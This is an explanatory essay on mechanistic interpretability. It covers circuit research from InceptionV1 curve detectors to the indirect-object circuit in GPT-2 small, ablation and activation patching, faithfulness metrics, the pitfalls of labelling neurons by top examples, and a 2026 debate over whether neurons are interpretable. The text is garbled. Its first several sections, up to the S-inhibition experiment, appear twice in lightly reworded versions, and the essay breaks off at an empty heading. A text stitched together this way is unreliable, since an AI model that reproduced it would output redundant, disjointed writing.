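# What a neural network circuit does, and what it takes to establish it

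## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to say what it does?

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that researchers believe is responsible for one particular task, such as detecting curves in a photograph or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A training procedure, not a designer, adjusts the millions or billions of numbers called the network's weights until the network performs well, so researchers have to work backwards from the result to learn how it does so. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, liken this to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software, which involves breaking it into parts, proposing a job for each part, and testing the proposals. In research on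 neural networks, testing these proposals has been much harder than making them.

### Where the practice came from

Circuit research began with image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) drew on thousands of hours spent studying single neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A neuron is the smallest computing unit of such a network. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes on the total if it is positive. The paper presents three claims as speculative. The first is that networks contain features that people can understand, where a feature is a single neuron or a fixed combination of neurons. The second is that weights join these features into circuits that people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, though the evidence for this was only anecdotal.

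The group's main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own angle. When the group optimised images to excite these neurons, the images came out as curves, and the photographs that excited the neurons most also contained curves. Artificial curves excited them too, but straight lines and sharp corners did not. As a curve was rotated, one neuron's response gradually faded while the response of the neuron tuned to the next angle grew. The group could also read a curve-detecting procedure off the incoming weights, and the later features that draw on these neurons detect circles, spirals and similar shapes. Finally, the group set the weights by hand, following their account of the circuit, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. Few later circuits have had such varied evidence behind them.

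Olah and colleagues called circuits "very much falsifiable", since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do. Seven months later, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, called for all interpretability research to be falsifiable, crediting earlier pleas for rigour by Lipton and by Doshi-Velez and Kim. They gave an example of how to strengthen a claim. No experiment could contradict the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of network function. A testable version is that removing such neurons should lower accuracy. A stronger version is that removing a neuron selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neuron is, while the rival hypothesis that the information lies across many neurons predicts a different result. *Rigorous Interpretation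 Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates current causal and mechanistic work somewhere in the middle of this scale, from weakly to moderately falsifiable.

### The parts of a language model

Much of the later work concerns language models, particularly GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list is called the residual stream at that token's position, and the model updates it layer by layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP. Each head and MLP takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it.

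Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token to another. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, and researchers say that it "attends" to the tokens with large weights. Half of the head's parameters determine these weights, by matching a "query" from the current position against "keys" from the tokens being weighted, and the other half determine what information the head moves. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.9 is a head in layer 9.

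A model can be drawn as a graph in which the nodes are heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one node to a later one that receives its output. Because everything passes through the shared residual stream, each component has an edge to every component in later layers. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of these nodes and edges, with a route from input to output. Researchers choose what counts as a node. Olah and colleagues used features, while most work on language models has used whole heads, which is coarser and riskier because a single head can do several unrelated things.

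### Removing and replacing parts

To find out whether a part is needed, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its output and observing the effect. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which is simple but arbitrary, because later components may depend on the part's usual average output. Mean ablation uses that average, computed over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation uses the part's output on one other prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the prompts. For example, if researchers average a head's output over many sentences with the same structure but different names, the average loses the particular name but keeps the information that a name belongs there. The choice of reference prompts therefore determines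 which information the ablation tests.

Activation patching is the closely related technique of copying activity from one run of the model into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and stores its internal activity. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome", and runs that prompt again with the activity at one layer and one token overwritten by the stored Eiffel Tower activity. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the patched activity carried the information that separates the two cases. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, resample ablation, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique.

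The standard test of a whole circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see how well the remainder does. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, use a normalised version:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is a score on the task, M is the full model, C is the circuit with the rest of the model ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it scores the same as the full model.

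A circuit can be faithful and still be incomplete. If a model contains two separate mechanisms for the same task, either of which is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model still have close scores when any set of parts K is removed from both. Minimality requires that the circuit have no unnecessary parts. For each part, there should be some situation, perhaps with other parts already removed, in which removing it makes a real difference. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient together, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

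### The indirect-object circuit

The natural next word in "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences of this type correctly, and the circuit they described became the most studied in any language model. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

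They proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. They attributed this procedure to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", record that the token before was "John" | Attend to the preceding token, in random text as well |
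| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where | Attend from the second "John" to the first; two of the three attend to repeats in random text |
| Induction | 4 | Send the same signal by way of the previous token heads | Attend from the second "John" to "went"; two of the four pass standard tests for induction on repeated random text |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", turn the name movers away from "John" | Patching them makes the name movers attend more to "John" |
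| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | Attention, correlation and copying tests |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | The copying test with its sign reversed |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are out of action | Their effect on the output appears or grows after ablation |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Using a refinement they called path patching, they replaced only what each head sends directly to the logits with what it sends on a sentence with three unrelated names, and held the other heads fixed. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out. On average, these heads put an attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. The more they attended to a name, the more they pushed the output towards it (a correlation above 0.81). The researchers then took the model's internal state at a name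 and passed it through each head's output weights, as though the head attended only to that name. The same name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They therefore called the three heads "name movers".

They next looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. These heads carry two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. They patched in activity from altered sentences to reverse one signal without changing the other. Reversing the name signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so the model favoured "John", and reversing both reduced it to −3.16. I think this is the best experiment in the paper because it tests what the heads transmit as well as whether they matter.

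## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to say what it does?

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that researchers believe performs a particular task, such as detecting curves in a photograph or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers look for circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Training adjusts a network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the network performs well. Nobody designs the method it ends up using, so researchers have to work backwards from the trained network to find it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) compare this to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. Researchers break the network into parts, propose a job for each part, and then test the proposals,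 which has turned out to be much harder than making them.

### Where the practice came from

Circuit research began with image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours spent studying single neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A neuron is the smallest computing unit of the network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive. The group made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that networks contain features that people can understand, where a feature is a single neuron or a fixed combination of neurons. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand. The third, for which they had only anecdotal evidence, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

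Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own angle. Images that the group optimised to excite the neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that excited them most. Artificial curves also excited them, but straight lines and sharp corners did not. As a curve was rotated, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron tuned to the next angle started. The group could also read a procedure for detecting curves from the incoming weights, and the later features that use these neurons detect shapes such as circles and spirals. When the group set the weights by hand, following their own account, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They conceded that some rare stimulus other than a curve might also excite the neurons.

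Olah and colleagues called circuits "very much falsifiable", since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do. Seven months later, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) called for all interpretability research to be falsifiable, crediting earlier pleas for rigour by Lipton and by Doshi-Velez and Kim. They also gave a worked example of how to strengthen a claim. No experiment could contradict the claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function. A testable version is that removing such neurons should lower accuracy. A stronger version is that removing a neuron selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neuron is, while the rival hypothesis that the information lies across many neurons predicts a different result.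 *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) credits causal and mechanistic work with coming closer to this standard, though its hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

### The parts of a language model

Much of the later work concerns language models, particularly GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers then update. This list is called the residual stream at that token's position. Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP. Each head and MLP takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it.

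Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token to another. At each position, a head gives a weight to the current token and each earlier one, and researchers say it "attends" to the tokens with large weights. Half of the head's parameters determine where it attends, by matching a "query" from the current position against "keys" from the tokens it can attend to. The other half determine what information it moves. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

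We can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to any later node that takes its output as input. Because everything passes through the shared residual stream, each component has an edge to every component in later layers. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes and edges, with a route from input to output. Researchers choose what counts as a node. Olah and colleagues used features, while much of the work on language models has used whole heads. Heads are a coarser unit, which carries a risk because a single head can do several unrelated things.

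### Removing and replacing parts

To test whether a part is needed, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output and measure how the model's behavior changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. This is simple but arbitrary, because later components may depend on the part's usual average output. Mean ablation uses that average, taken over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation uses the part's output on one other prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the prompts. For example, averaging a head's output over many sentences with the same structure but different names removes the particular name but keeps the information that a name belongs there. The choice of reference prompts therefore determines which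 information the ablation removes.

Activation patching is the closely related technique of copying activity from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and stores its internal activity. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". Finally, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activity at one layer and one token with the stored activity from the same place in the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the patched activity carried the information that separates the two cases. Other names for the technique include causal tracing, resample ablation, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation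 patching*, 2024).

The standard test of a whole circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see how well the remainder does. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, use a normalised version:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is a score on the task, M is the full model, C is the circuit with the rest of the model ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit scores the same as ∅, and 1 means it scores the same as M.

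If a model contains two separate mechanisms for the same task, either of which is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but omits the other. Completeness rules this out by requiring the circuit and the model to have similar scores after any set of the circuit's parts is removed from both. Minimality requires every part of the circuit to matter in some situation, perhaps with other parts already removed, so that taking it out makes a real difference. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

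### The indirect-object circuit

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes such sentences correctly. The circuit they described became the most studied in any language model. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

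"Interpretability in the Wild" proposes that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The paper attributes this procedure to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", record that the token before was "John" | Attend to the preceding token, in random text as well |
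| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where | Attend from the second "John" to the first; two of the three attend to repeats in random text |
| Induction | 4 | Send the same signal by way of the previous token heads | Attend from the second "John" to "went"; two of the four pass standard tests for induction on repeated random text |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", turn the name movers away from "John" | Patching them makes the name movers attend more to "John" |
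| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | Attention, correlation and copying tests |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | The copying test with its sign reversed |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are out of action | Their direct effect on the output after ablation of the name movers |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Using a refinement they called path patching, they replaced only what each head sends directly to the logits with its activity on a sentence with three unrelated names, and held the other heads fixed. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out as helping the right answer. Their attention weight on the indirect object averaged 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they pushed the output towards it (a correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues then took the model's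 internal state at a name and passed it through each head's output weights, as though the head attended to nothing else. In over 95% of samples, that name was among the five highest logits, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads "name movers" because they copy names to the output in this way.

They next looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. These heads carry one signal about which name is repeated and another about where it first appeared. By patching in activity from altered sentences, they could reverse either signal without changing the other. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, so the model favoured "John", and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. This is probably the most informative experiment in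 the paper, because it tests what the heads transmit as well as whether they matter.

The evidence is weaker for other parts of the circuit. Wang and colleagues list checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads that they did not have time to run. They could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". The circuit also contains no MLPs. They left the MLPs running throughout, but the model cannot do the task at all when every MLP after the first is removed.

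The paper reports mixed scores. With every head outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This is a simple ratio, whereas the normalised formula also subtracts a score for the fully ablated model. A circuit with half as many heads did about as well, which suggests that faithfulness alone establishes little. On completeness, the circuit and the model stayed close when the authors removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that left the two 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell what the circuit was missing. On minimality, every head made a difference of at least 1% of the original score in some setting, which is a low threshold. Later, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi,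 Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) found that the circuit fails strict statistical versions of these criteria, and Miller and colleagues found that its faithfulness depends heavily on the ablation method.

### Four claims about one head

Someone who calls head 9.9 a name mover may mean any of four things: that the head matters for this task, that it copies names, that it copies "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads reduce its attention to "John", or that all of this also happens in untested sentences. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw much the same distinctions, between causal relevance, causal role, organisation, and what stays the same when conditions change. People often conflate these claims, even though they need different evidence.

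Showing that head 9.9 matters requires an intervention and a statement of the prompts, the replacement value and the score. Path patching supplies this evidence, but it doesn't establish more than that. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablating a circuit shows an effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, not that the behaviour resides there and nowhere else. An ablation can also make a head that matters, such as 9.9, look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads made up for the loss.

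The claim that head 9.9 copies names is about a computation. For such claims, Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation and derive what should change under intervention and what should stay the same. One rival account is that the head copies any token it attends to. Forcing its attention onto "apple" would separate the two accounts, because only a general copier would raise the logit of "apple". The copying test cannot decide between them, because Wang and colleagues ran it only on names. They did notice that most of their name-moving heads, including the negative and backup ones, also affect next-token prediction in repeated random text. If that holds for head 9.9, "name mover" describes what the head does in these sentences but is too narrow an account of what it computes.

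Even if we knew every head's job, we might not know how the jobs depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with mice, which have an area that prepares movements in each half of the brain. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the time to move. It took both experiments to show that each side could restore the other. For head 9.9, the equivalent is to disturb the link from the S-inhibition heads and measure the intermediate step, which is where the head attends. Wang and colleagues did this for the name movers, and attention moved from "Mary" to "John", as their account requires. This part of the organisation therefore has good support, better than the support for some of the individual jobs.

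The original prompts came from 15 templates and 100 English first names, so checking whether the account holds more broadly requires other prompts. Wang and colleagues also tried sentences in which both names occur twice, by inserting a remark such as "Mary had a good day". The three-step procedure then has no name left to output, so the model should make more errors. As predicted, it ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting an extra "John" instead caused no such increase. But the model still ranked the right name higher in roughly three cases out of four, which the procedure does not explain. The S-inhibition heads also now attended to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from the original sentences. A brief check of GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, found a similarly small set of heads driving the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

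## What can examples of a component's activity show?

Wang and colleagues tested what the name mover heads write to the output before naming them. Researchers often name neurons on less evidence. They run a large collection of text or images through the network, sort the items by how strongly one neuron responded to each, and check whether the top ten or twenty have something in common. If the top sentences all begin with a date, they call the neuron a date neuron.

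In 2023 a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated it and wrote a short label. GPT-4 then used only the label to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of ten other passages, five containing some of the neuron's strongest activations and five picked at random. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The team labelled about 300,000 neurons this way, and about 1,700 of the labels scored 0.8 or more.

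*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows with an example that a wrong label can still earn a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about 2001, but the five strongest passages all contain "2000", as it predicts. The test reveals the mistake only if at least one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a fraction p of all passages contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. With "2001" in one passage out of 10,000, the test would miss the error 99.95% of the time.

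### One unit, three meanings

What the top examples have in common also depends on which text the researcher sorts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) sorted 164,246 questions from Quora by how strongly they activated unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. The top questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. The top sentences from novels described someone pulling a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher using only one of these datasets would have had a convincing label for the unit, even though the top ten questions made up just 0.006% of the Quora dataset.

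Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested 25 units picked at random and 33 random directions, each an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the units. As a control, they added 29 sets of ten randomly drawn sentences. Two annotators read each set without knowing whether it held top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Each unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, so unit 221 was not unusual. A clear pattern in a unit's top examples therefore doesn't show that the unit is special, since arbitrary mixtures of units produce clear patterns about as often.

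The explanation is largely that BERT gives similar sentences similar activity, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest out in any direction therefore tend to be close together, so they resemble each other even if the direction doesn't represent anything. Looking beyond the top ten, the group found that some words became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. In any one dataset, 23–30% of the unit–word pairs they checked showed this pattern, but only 7.4% showed it in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

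This result may not apply to neurons inside an MLP. The units were entries in the list of numbers that BERT's last layer outputs, the counterpart of the residual stream in GPT-2. Many components write to that list, so there was less reason to expect a single entry to have a meaning of its own.

The result for random sentences is also a reason to be cautious about readers' judgments. Both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and only one did in another 38%. So at least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the sets that had none by design, although some shared topics will turn up by chance. The annotators did not know which sets were meant to have a pattern. A researcher who already suspects what a neuron does, and who also chooses which examples to print, could go wrong far more easily.

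Researchers also choose which neurons to show. Papers that optimise images to excite neurons tend to open with pictures that anyone could describe, while the pictures for randomly chosen neurons in a deep layer are usually much less clear. A network has thousands of neurons and many more connections, so someone who looks through enough of them will find a few that fit an appealing explanation. These papers seldom correct for how many the researchers looked at. Agreement between the top photographs and the optimised picture helps only a little, because both show only what excites the neuron most, not what else it responds to.

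### Testing the written labels

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the OpenAI labels that had scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, discarded the faulty ones, and tested whether the neuron fired on the rest. They also searched a large corpus for strings that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

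On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that their labels covered (the precision), and the labels covered 50% of the strings that made the neurons fire (the recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron for four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003. The labels carried some information, since the real pairs scored 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while labels paired with randomly chosen neurons scored zero. But GPT-4's own scores did not predict which of the 300 labels were better. Their correlation with the combined measure was −0.1, though they all lay in the narrow range above 0.8.

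These figures depend on what counts as firing, which Huang and colleagues defined as any activation above zero. This low threshold makes high precision easier to reach, since even a faint response to "Thursday" would have counted. It also makes high recall harder to reach, because a label that GPT-4 wrote for a neuron's strongest responses had to cover its weakest ones too.

They then tested whether the model uses a neuron in the way its label suggests. For a neuron labelled "years", they could give the model "The year after 2023 is" and patch in the neuron's activation from a prompt about another year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match. They found little or no effect of this kind. The test is demanding because a single neuron has to change the answer by itself, but we would learn much more from a label that passed than from one that only matches examples.

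### The 2026 dispute over neurons

By 2023 many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons. The leading explanation for the difficulty was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. In January 2026, however, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al.) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

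The argument became public that October, when Nick Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had co-written *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI labelling project, so he was rejecting some of his own evidence.

The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now holds that it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. If he is right, the examples misled researchers by making one simple job look like two unrelated ones, the opposite of what happened with BERT. The neuron should then also fire on V shapes that are not part of a cat or a car, and should not fire on cats and cars whose V is hidden. Such predictions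 matter because almost any two kinds of picture share some shape, which is easy to find afterwards.

A second piece of evidence was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata had taken this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% of those in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret.

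For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. He estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and that 2–4% are not yet understood. The OpenAI project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

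The two figures are hard to compare because the models, tools and counting rules all differ. Cammarata's rule is fairly generous. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", and he treats such additions as natural extensions of a single function. He says the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes. He also gives a good reason to distrust some of the older, messier results. A neuron for the Titanic appeared to have unrelated functions because the labelling tool used only the preceding words, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next.

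Other researchers were unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford, who co-wrote the 2023 audit of neuron labels, thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much. Hilton's figure need not contradict Cammarata's, because someone could label nearly every neuron in a model and still not know how the neurons work together to produce an answer. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

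Goodfire's technical evidence came in November, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. The researchers had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and then tested the descriptions. Given only a description, a model could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, activity simulated from the description made up for 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Models could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

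This is much better evidence than a list of top examples. A wrong description is particularly unlikely to pass the writing test, though the test can't show what else makes the neuron fire. The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because, as Huang and colleagues noted, random text contains few near misses. For example, Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for "Colorado" that on rare occasions fires for "Tornado". A test on random passages would almost never catch a label that left this out. Their results are also clearest for strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where they find that neurons have most of their influence. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) rose by only 2.9%.

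*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a pseudonymous group, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear label, an explanation of a single token could involve hundreds of thousands of them. The group also points out that Goodfire left one always-active expert untouched. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% Goodfire reported.

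In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), returned to the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in BERT. The critic asked which texts Goodfire had used and suggested testing the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts written to break a model's safeguards, and on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Descriptions based on ordinary text are least likely to hold in unfamiliar situations like these, which are the ones safety researchers care about most.

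The strongest independent support for Cammarata's side comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on references to John the Ripper, which is software for cracking passwords, and also on references to the Gospel writer John. These subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. Its automated label, which describes only when it fires, doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. That may be why Huang and colleagues saw so little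 effect when they changed one neuron at a time.

A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used such neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that models probably pack extra features into the residual stream, but that doing the same in the neurons would create too much interference. If so, the BERT result and the new ones could both be right, since they concern different parts of a model.

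Together, the November results make it likely that neurons are easier to interpret than the 2023 labels suggested, at least when they fire strongly. There is much less evidence for the 90% figure. At the end of November, inneratom-ai was still planning a labelling study to test it.

### What a better example study does

In a better study, researchers choose the label and the level of activity that counts as firing before the test begins. Otherwise they can stretch "days of the week" to "words about time" when a passage doesn't fit. People who don't know how active the neuron was on each passage should then judge whether the label applies.

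The passages should cover the whole range of activity, including zero, and come from several kinds of text. There also need to be many of them. If ten passages drawn at random from those that make a neuron fire all fit the label, the label could still fail on up to 26% of such passages, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 passages with no exceptions. Ten top examples support even less, because they leave the rest of the range untested.

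The study should count both the times the neuron fires when the concept is absent and the times it doesn't fire when the concept is present. Finding the second kind of error requires a deliberate search, because the top examples leave out every input on which the neuron didn't fire. Huang and colleagues, for example, generated strings from the label. Running the same procedure on random directions and on labels swapped between neurons would also show how well a meaningless label scores. The study should report errors separately for weak, middling and strong activity, since a label that fits the top 3% of activations may be wrong about the rest.

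## What does removing a component show?

A component's top-activating examples show when it is active but not whether the model uses it. Ablation can show this, but the size of the effect depends on the prompts, the score, the replacement value and how the rest of the model responds. Ablation also doesn't identify what the component was computing.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the 6502, a chip from early home computers, and removed its transistors one at a time while it ran three video games. Removing certain transistors stopped one game, such as Donkey Kong, but not the others. These transistors are switches in general-purpose parts, such as adders, but a neuroscientist who interpreted the result like a brain lesion study might conclude that they were specific to Donkey Kong. Removing them correctly showed that Donkey Kong depended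 on them, but was misleading about what they did.

### Two components and one output

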